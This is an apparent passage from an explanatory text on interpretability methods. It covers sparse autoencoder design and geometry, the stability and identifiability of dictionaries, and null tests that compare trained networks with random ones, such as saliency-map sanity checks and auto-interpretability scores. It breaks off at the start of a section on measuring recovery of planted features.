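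*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition in terms of convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. A single ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's hull doesn't touch the hull of all the other data. A group of latents that must all be active can isolate a concept as long as the concept's hull contains none of the other data points. For example, three flat boundaries can enclose the near cluster in a triangle. A ReLU dictionary may therefore contain a concept as a combination of latents, but a researcher who inspects the latents one at a time will miss it.

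### A dictionary based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each latent has a prototype, a point $w_i$ in activation space. The latent's score is higher the closer the activation vector is to that point:

$$v_i = -\lambda \lVert h - w_i \rVert_2^2$$

SpaDE then replaces the scores with the nearest vector whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. This operation, called sparsemax, lets the number of active latents vary. With two latents and $\lambda = 0.25$, both equal 0.5 midway between their prototypes. When a point's squared distances to the two prototypes differ by 4 or more, only the latent with the nearer prototype is active. Prototypes at (1, 0) and (1.5, 2.6) are a squared distance of 7 apart, so each cluster centre activates only its own latent. In the experiment, SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both near and far clusters.

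| Design | Where one latent can be active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A half-space | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Pyramids with a common tip | Concepts differ in direction and need equally many latents |
| SpaDE | A region around a prototype | Concepts lie at a distance from each other |

Another experiment tested TopK's assumption that every concept needs equally many latents. It used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. With $k = 16$, it would therefore have described two clusters well and the other three badly. The other designs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters, and with one setting SpaDE's number of active latents almost matched each cluster's dimension.

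The differences also appeared in trained networks. In a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar, some SpaDE latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. Hindupur and colleagues gave the other designs an advantage, since they reported those designs' best results from many settings but fixed SpaDE's settings in advance. In DINOv2, a vision network, SpaDE had the best-matching latents for all ten image classes, with perfect scores for four, including French horns and petrol pumps.

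These results show that changing the encoder changes which concepts a researcher finds. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE finds the concepts the network uses. The artificial clusters suit a method based on distance, and people had chosen the categories used as labels in the other experiments. The concepts were also all mutually exclusive, as parts of speech and image classes usually are, but in text several concepts often apply to one word, as with "Canada". Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is best in general, and they warn that it can produce latents for special cases.

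Even small design choices can affect the geometry that a dictionary reports. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, analyse autoencoders whose encoder reuses the dictionary vectors. Suppose an activation vector is $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ have length one and their dot product is $\rho$. Without an offset, the first latent's value is

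$$d_1 \cdot (z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2) = z_1 + \rho z_2$$

This equals the correct value, $z_1$, only if $\rho = 0$. Training therefore pushes latents that are active together towards perpendicular directions, even if the network's own features overlap. Separate encoder weights or an offset weaken this effect. In Costa and Tolooshams's experiments on the language model Pythia-160M, latents that were active together overlapped less in the more constrained designs.

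### From one token to the next

Standard sparse autoencoders process each token, a word or piece of a word, separately. Their training objective adds up the penalties $R(z_t)$ over all tokens $t$, and in the Bayesian reading a sum of penalties is a product of priors:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that, under the prior, the concepts at one token are independent of those at every other token, and the average number of concepts per token is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

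Activations in two language models matched neither assumption. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activation vectors occupy at each position in a text. The number rose steadily through the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data made to have the same statistics at every position. They also found that the activation vectors of the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance at the current token. Some of this is expected from geometry alone, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors.

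A wrong prior does not always produce wrong latents. If the activation vectors at neighbouring tokens are similar, the encoder will often activate the same latents for both, even though the prior treats the tokens as independent. The independence assumption matters most when several sets of latents reconstruct a token about equally well, because nothing in the method favours the set that fits the preceding text.

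Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation vector into two parts. An attention layer predicts one part as a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and a standard sparse autoencoder describes what is left. On web text, this explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK autoencoder, but the predicted part contained information that was hard to see in standard latents:

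- In 50 stories written by GPT-5, the predicted parts were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Standard latents mostly grouped tokens by the word itself.
- In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but readers tend to take it as a noun at first. The predicted parts related the phrases in such sentences in almost the same way as in unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". Standard latents did not.
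- In conversations, the predicted parts separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly from token to token.

Some of this structure could come from the method. Averages over the past tend to change slowly, because neighbouring tokens share most of their past. Tokens from the same event are also closer together in the text, so comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances would be more informative.

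The same concern applies to an experiment in which the text was a random walk on a small network of words. The predicted parts recovered the network's layout, but a random walk visits neighbouring words one after another, so averaging over recent tokens could alone place their representations close together. Lubana and colleagues got better evidence by replacing the representation of the last word with that of another word and checking whether the model now predicted that word's neighbours. It did for four of nine words when they replaced the predicted part, and for none when they used the other representations.

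The division into two parts also depends on training. In Llama models, the sparse part sometimes did most of the reconstruction and the predicted part did little, until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK. The sparse part also dominated in a deeper layer of Llama, which may mean that standard autoencoders suit deep layers better. Temporal Feature Analysis also makes the untested assumption that what remains after prediction is independent from token to token.

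### Curved concepts

A continuous concept, such as colour or temperature, may lie along a curve in activation space. Suppose a network represents hue as a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at once. If only one latent may be active, the best dictionary spreads its vectors evenly around the circle, and each covers one stretch of it. With $n$ latents, the average squared error is

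$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

Seven latents explain about 94% of the variance, and twelve explain 98%. A researcher would find seven colours in the smaller dictionary and twelve in the larger one, although the network represents a continuous range. Rotating the whole set of vectors leaves the error unchanged, so the boundaries between the colours are arbitrary too.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each data point was a sum of points from a few shapes. TopK autoencoders described the shapes best when about four latents were active. With fewer, different latents covered separate pieces of a shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call *shattering*. With more, many redundant latents described the same shape, which they call *dilution*.

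They then trained autoencoders of five types on Llama 3.1 8B, including L1, TopK and Matryoshka designs. Concepts such as years, days of the week and temperatures formed curves in the model's activations, but none of the designs described them with a small, fixed group of latents. Most dictionaries contained latents for the last digit of the year, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. For days of the week, the boundaries between latents reflected each design's geometry, with TopK dividing the space by angle and L1 using flat cuts.

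Bhalla and colleagues also moved activation vectors between the average positions for different values of a concept, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The model's output changed smoothly and as the order of the values predicts. The match with the order is stronger evidence for a curve than the smoothness, which is weak evidence alone because the output of any continuous network changes smoothly when its activations do.

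One remedy is to look for groups of latents that together describe a curve. The latents in a group may have dictionary vectors that point in very different directions, and those for separate pieces of the curve may never be active together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to activate together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and suggested a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The researchers call the approach a workaround because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

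### When is a dictionary unique?

Rotating the latents around the circle gives many equally good dictionaries, and a similar problem affects any attempt to recover hidden factors from data alone. Suppose two independent factors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, both follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The combinations

$$a = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

are also independent and follow the same distribution. No amount of data can show whether the true factors are $s_1$ and $s_2$ or $a$ and $b$. Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2019: without assumptions about the data and the method, no one can guarantee recovery of the true factors from unlabelled data. Sparsity is one such assumption. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are rarely non-zero together, most data points lie on two lines, which identify the original factors.

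Classical results give conditions under which sparsity is enough to determine the latent values. Suppose every input has at most $m$ active features, and two different sets of latent values, $z$ and $z'$, reconstruct it exactly. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2m$ non-zero entries. This is impossible if every group of $2m$ or fewer dictionary vectors is linearly independent, so under that condition the latent values are unique. The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet the condition for one active feature but not for two, because they sum to zero. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) notes that recovering the dictionary itself takes further strong assumptions, even without noise.

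Checking every group of dictionary vectors is infeasible, so researchers often use the largest cosine similarity between any two of them, ignoring sign. If $m$ latents are active, their values are unique when this similarity is below $1/(2m - 1)$. For 40 active latents, the limit is about 0.013. But in a dictionary of 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions, a typical size for a small language model, some pair must have a similarity of at least 0.033. The latent values might still be unique, but this test can't guarantee it.

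Training can also stop at a wrong dictionary when a correct one exists. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. One latent equals 1 for both features, and its dictionary vector is (½, ½). The other latent is never active. The squared error is ½ for each feature, while a correct dictionary would have none. Small changes to the encoder alone or the dictionary alone don't reduce the error, and the inactive latent receives no gradient. Tang and colleagues prove that such stopping points are common. They also present a dictionary that has almost no reconstruction error, even though none of its vectors match a true feature.

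Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows. On artificial data, a BatchTopK autoencoder recovered 89.4% of the unanchored features with this method, up from 84.8% without it. But in a real network the researcher has to choose the anchors, for example by averaging the activation vectors of labelled images, so anchoring adds a prior about which concepts matter.

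### How much do dictionaries change between runs?

A dictionary's training starts from random weights, so researchers can test its stability by retraining with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) and found that only about 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary for Llama 3 8B recurred across seeds.

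Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should compare the latents' activity as well as the dictionary vectors. They prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary can allow different latents to be active on the same input. They also prove that two runs must nearly agree on both if three conditions hold:

- Both runs reconstruct the data with little error.
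- The dictionary vectors that the data activate together are close to perpendicular.
- The data contain sufficiently varied combinations of latents.

The last condition excludes latents that always occur together, which would raise the same problem as the duplicated input.

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in three steps. They first allowed negative latents, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty on overlap between latents likely to be active together, and finally an encoder that refines its output over five iterations. The table compares pairs of runs. Vector similarity is the average cosine similarity of matched dictionary vectors, and shared activity is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

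| Design | Vector similarity, artificial data | Shared activity, artificial data | Vector similarity, Pythia-160M | Shared activity, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative latents | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

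On the artificial data, the full design was almost perfectly stable. But the features in those data could be negative, which suits the new design and violates an assumption of TopK. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the least agreement between runs, so a researcher who chose a dictionary by its error would have picked the least stable one. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

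### Agreement and truth

Stability across training runs is easier to measure than correctness, but runs can also produce similar results because they share the method's assumptions. For example, a sparsity penalty favours absorption in every run, so a "starts with S" latent may fail to fire on the same words across seeds.

Autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn dictionaries that resemble each other more than they resemble the true one. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 known dictionary vectors in 80 dimensions, trained each autoencoder design with ten seeds, and matched the resulting vectors as closely as possible. Standard autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.57 to each other and 0.48 to the true dictionary. Matryoshka autoencoders were also more similar to each other than to the true dictionary.

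If the runs' errors were independent, two vectors from different runs that each have a similarity of $r$ to the true vector would have an average similarity of about $r^2$ to each other. For the standard design, this gives 0.23, much less than the observed 0.57, which suggests that the runs made similar errors. The calculation is rough because matching the vectors as well as possible raises all these similarities, even for random vectors.

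Wang and colleagues' design, the ordered sparse autoencoder, trains the latents in a fixed order, with the most frequent features first. On artificial data, its similarity to the true features was 0.81 and the similarity between runs was 0.66, the value expected if the runs' errors were independent. The artificial features differed strongly in frequency, so ordering by frequency was the right prior for these data. In Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features, the ordered design was more stable than Matryoshka autoencoders for the first latents in the order but less stable across the whole dictionary.

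Disagreement between runs is also hard to interpret. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two dictionaries suggest different mechanisms, they can't both be right. Bhalla and colleagues reply that different dictionaries can be equally valid descriptions of the same curve. On the colour circle, one run might find latents that point up, down, left and right, and another might find the four diagonals. The best-matched vectors would have a similarity of only 0.71, yet both sets reconstruct the circle perfectly. Comparing the planes that the two sets span would show that they describe the same structure.

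## What do the methods report on an untrained network?

Agreement between training runs doesn't show that the network learned what a method reports. A null test checks this by applying the method to a system that can't have learned it. In the best-known example, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked what emotion each person was feeling. Of the 8,064 small volumes (voxels) they tested for a response to the photographs, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

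At that threshold, about 8 of 8,064 independent voxels should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels share noise, so false responses also tend to form clusters. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold. For the journal version of the study, they checked 260 comparable studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 193 had made this correction.

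*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT language model with random weights. The paper averages the activation vectors for each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then checks whether the main directions of variation correlate with positive or negative sentiment. Some do at p < 0.05, but one test in twenty passes that threshold by chance, and a correction like the one for the salmon should remove these correlations. A probe trained on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than guessing, but for a different reason.

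Suppose the random network gives each word $w$ its own random vector $e_w$. If a text has $n$ words and $w$ occurs $c_w$ times, a probe with weights $v$ computes the following from the average vector $\bar h$:

$$v \cdot \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w\,(v \cdot e_w)$$

The probe therefore gives each word a weight, $v \cdot e_w$, and adds these up. Random vectors for a few hundred words are almost certainly linearly independent in BERT's 768 dimensions, so training the probe can give those words any weights, such as 1 for "excellent" and −1 for "awful". This calculation applies to the vectors that enter the network. Random layers distort those vectors but don't erase all their information.

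In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies of the network, although the difference grew in later layers.

### Saliency maps and edge detectors

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) was an influential early use of random networks in interpretability. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for an image network's prediction. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score of the predicted class.

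Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, one block at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the resulting maps with those from the trained network. They did the same with smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the gradient for each pixel | The map changes |
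| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's channels by their gradients | The map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Multiplies gradients by pixel values | The object stays visible, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU | The map hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | The map hardly changes |

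When a method multiplies gradients by pixel values, the object stays visible in the map even if the gradients are random. Suppose a row of pixels from a handwritten digit has the values (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), where 0 is the background. Random gradients of (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.5, 0.9) give the products (0, 0, 0.8, −0.5, 0). The pen stroke appears because the background pixels are zero, whatever the network computes. Only the sizes and signs of the values within the stroke depend on the network, and a map of absolute values hides the signs.

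In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. Gradient maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as relevant, so a person could easily think they explained a sensible prediction.

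Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation. A possible reason can be seen in a network with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient then depends only on which nearby filter positions give positive results. Within an area of uniform brightness, this pattern is the same everywhere, so all the pixels get the same gradient and only the edges stand out. This happens even with a random filter. Adebayo and colleagues therefore describe the architecture as a prior, which can influence the explanation before the network has learned anything.

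Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task confounded this test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight it. A random network may preserve the digit's shape well enough to produce a similar map, in which case the similarity can't be used to judge the method. They suspect that ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object, have a similar problem.

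They designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a network with random weights. They got similar results with pictures that contained a digit and a shape, using one network trained to name the digit and another trained to name the shape.

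These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But for pictures with one object, the trained and random networks still produce similar maps, so the examples don't show that those maps are informative. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method can't explain a network it ignores. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass it on their tasks.

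### Auto-interpretability scores on random language models

The same problem arises when sparse autoencoders are applied to language models. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents or more, so researchers usually have another language model describe and score them. An explainer model writes a short description of a latent from texts in which the latent is strongly active. A scorer model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other texts.

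In the original version of this procedure, by Bills and colleagues (2023), the scorer predicts the latent's activation for each token. Paulo and colleagues (2024) introduced two tests that need less compute. In *detection*, the scorer decides which texts contain tokens that activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

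Heap, Lawson and colleagues mainly used fuzzing in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Their score is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network.

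| Version | Weights after the embeddings | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Random, with the same match |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | Random, with the same match | Learned |
| Step 0 | Pythia's original weights before training | Pythia's original embeddings before training |
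| Noise control | Learned | New random vector each time a token occurs |

In the noise control, the word "small" enters the network as a different vector each time, so a latent can't consistently respond to it. The three random versions don't have this problem, because each word keeps the same vector.

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters describe and score them. In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Across model sizes, the random versions were generally much closer to the trained one than to the control in auto-interpretability and in how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models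 grew.

The results were similar when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text or varied the number of latents. A bigger problem for the auto-interpretability score is that it was similar for two dictionaries for the same trained one-billion-parameter model, even though one reconstructed the activations much worse. That dictionary was very small and had only four active latents per token, compared with 32 in the standard one.

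One latent from a randomised network was active on the word "small", but the explainer described it as responding to adjectives of size and to things described by their size. This description was too broad, since one of the example texts also contained "large", which did not activate the latent. A scorer could still often use the description to recognise the correct examples, because "small" is an adjective of size, so a latent for one word can get a high score as a latent for a general concept.

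### What did differ

Heap and colleagues expected the trained networks to have more abstract latents, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its most activating texts, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way, so most of their latents continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

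High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, since a latent that responded equally to eight unrelated words would also reach 3 bits. The noise control's latents also had high entropy, but their descriptions were poor. In the randomised versions of the largest model, latents that responded to more tokens generally had lower auto-interpretability scores. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high scores. These latents responded to many different words that one description could cover, which is stronger evidence of learned structure than either number alone. Heap and colleagues treat the measure as a proof of concept and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in randomised ones.

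Earlier studies had distinguished trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues (2023) did so using auto-interpretability scores for a one-layer language model. This is consistent with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models, but it doesn't explain why the gap narrows as the models get larger.

Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison with a chess model in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). The model had learned to predict moves from text records of 16 million human games, and 99.8% of its predictions were legal. A linear probe could read the position of the pieces from its activations. According to Heap and colleagues, autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

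In chess, researchers can compare latents with the actual board without needing a language model to describe them. Shi and colleagues describe two scores for this comparison. *Coverage* measures how well single latents identify properties of the board, such as a knight on a particular square. *Board reconstruction* first selects latents that were at least 95% precise for a property in one set of games, then uses them to predict the board in new games. The best chess dictionaries scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on board reconstruction.

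Locating a chess piece usually requires tracking earlier moves, so a random network can't score well just by preserving the latest symbol. Heap and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. In language, most concepts are rare and tied to particular words, which suits a sparse dictionary even without training, whereas useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare.

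But even the chess scores need a baseline. Shi and colleagues point out that when the score included pieces on their starting squares, board reconstruction reached 0.52 in the chess model's first layer, where probes find little information about the board. Many pieces stay on those squares for much of a game, so one can often predict their position without following the moves.

### Randomising the dictionary

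A null test can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with three kinds of autoencoder:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random dictionary vectors throughout training. Only the encoder learns, so training can change when each latent is active but not its direction.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each dictionary vector move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or higher.
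- The *frozen encoder* keeps the random directions that the encoder uses to compute its scores. Training can change only the thresholds for activity and the dictionary vectors.

They trained these autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with fully trained ones. In the headline results, the random baselines scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72. The auto-interpretability score is the share of texts for which a language model correctly predicts whether a latent is active. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most closely associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment.

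For example, the editing test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still predict that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The baseline scores come from more than one design. The table shows the results for BatchTopK autoencoders in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, using the random starting directions that performed better for each design.

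| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes closest to the fully trained autoencoder in probing but does much worse in editing. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, because it would preserve every fact but change none. The frozen decoder's score exceeds 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the fully trained autoencoder's. In a later layer of Gemma, every design, including the fully trained autoencoder, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test showed hardly any successful editing there.

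The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained one in editing, but its dictionary is not very random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction of length one perpendicular to $r$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with a given feature. Training can therefore turn a latent towards almost any feature until their similarity is about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen vector has almost no chance of matching an arbitrary feature to within 0.8, but a similarity of 0.6 could be enough for a useful latent. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

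The probing result is a stronger criticism. Random directions reach a probing score of 0.69, so a score of 0.72 is weak evidence that training the dictionary is useful. Random directions can score well because one of 73,728 latents is likely to correlate with a concept by chance, and because the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Fully trained autoencoders still did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons, 20 of 30 editing comparisons and all 30 comparisons of explained variance, so the baselines don't show that training the dictionary is useless.

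Auto-interpretability scores also carry some information, since the frozen encoder scored lower than the fully trained autoencoder. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual measures and recommend that designers of new autoencoders report how much their autoencoders outperform the frozen versions.

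### Why a method can fail

A method may fail a null test because its metric misses a real difference between the networks. This partly explains the Pythia results, since entropy separated networks with similar auto-interpretability scores.

In other cases, the result comes from the method itself. Gradient times input produces the outline of a digit for any network, and Sutter and colleagues, using nonlinear alignment maps, found an algorithm in language models that couldn't do the task. A better score would not fix this, because the explanation would still contain something that isn't in the network. One possible check, suggested by Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, is to choose a case where the correct explanations of the trained and random networks differ, and see whether the method's explanations differ too.

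The random network may also contain the structure that the method reports. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, $h = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer with a random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wh = (WD)\,z$$

The feature directions change from the columns of $D$ to those of $WD$, but the values in $z$ stay the same. An autoencoder that recovers these values from the random layer is correct, because the random weights preserved the sparsity of the input.

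The noise control supports this reading. It had trained weights but no consistent word vectors, and its auto-interpretability scores were near chance. High scores on random networks therefore seem to depend on structured input, and the explainer and scorer don't produce them from arbitrary activity. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can create sparse structure. They passed sparse artificial data and Gaussian noise through a small random network with a ReLU layer. Autoencoders could describe the two outputs almost equally sparsely, although the inputs had differed much more. They don't establish which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

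More than one of these causes can apply at once. In the Pythia experiments, the random networks preserved the identity of words, so the autoencoders had real information to recover. The score also did not measure whether the latents captured anything more than that.

### Choosing the null network

Resetting all the weights destroys everything that training produced, so if a method's results then differ from those on the trained network, the difference doesn't show which part of what was learned is responsible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several milder nulls that each keep more of the trained network.

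| Null | What it keeps | What a difference from the original suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed to the finding |
| Random weights after learned embeddings | The learned word vectors as well | Training of the later layers contributed |
| Random weights in one block | All other blocks | The finding depends on that block |
| Randomly rotated activation vectors | All lengths and angles | The finding depends on individual neurons |
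| Partly trained network | What the network had learned by then | Later training contributed |
| Shuffled labels for a probe | The whole network | The activations contain information about the labels |

A milder null isn't always a stricter one. If $Q$ is a rotation, a probe with weights $v$ satisfies

$$v \cdot h = (Qv) \cdot (Qh)$$

A linear probe can reach exactly the same accuracy on rotated activations as on the original ones by rotating its weights. A researcher who used rotation as the null for a linear probe would therefore always find no difference, even if the network had learned the property. Rotation is a useful null for a claim about a single neuron, because it mixes that neuron with all the others.

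Randomising a network's layers while keeping its trained embeddings can help locate where the network stores knowledge. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests this with probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained network differed from 100 partly randomised copies by about 25 standard deviations.

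That number is large partly because the random copies gave such similar results. It does not mean that the later layers added most of the geographical information, much of which was already in the embeddings. The embeddings are also a product of training, so a researcher who randomised the whole network would have credited the information in them to training too, but would not have learned that it was there before the first layer.

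For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than fully random copies of the network, because much of this information is already in the word vectors and survives random layers.

The scale of the random weights matters too. Heap and colleagues found that Pythia models with re-randomised weights resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 models did, especially in the L1 norm of the latents in larger models. They suspect this is because the re-randomised weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A researcher who compared a trained model only with its step-0 version could mistake a change in the scale of the weights for learned features.

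Testing many random copies takes little compute for a probe but much more for a sparse autoencoder, because each copy requires training a new autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each one. At that rate, the twenty random copies needed for a p-value of 0.048 would take about 240 hours for a single layer.

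## Do sparse autoencoders recover features planted in synthetic data?

A comparison with random networks can expose an uninformative score, but it can't show which latents are right because nobody has a list of a trained network's true features. In a planted test, researchers can check this because they choose the features themselves. They make artificial activation vectors from these features, train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors, and check whether it finds the features.

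### Making the data

The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Draw a direction of length one for each feature, usually at random.
2. For each artificial input, decide which features are active, giving each feature its own probability.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature, multiply its direction by that strength, and add up the results.

In symbols, the activation vector is

$$a = \sum_i z_i\, c_i\, d_i$$

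where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength, and $z_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose two features in a plane have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both are active, with strengths 2 and 1. The activation vector is then (2.6, 0.8). The autoencoder receives only these two numbers, while the researcher also knows the directions and strengths behind them.

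### Measuring recovery

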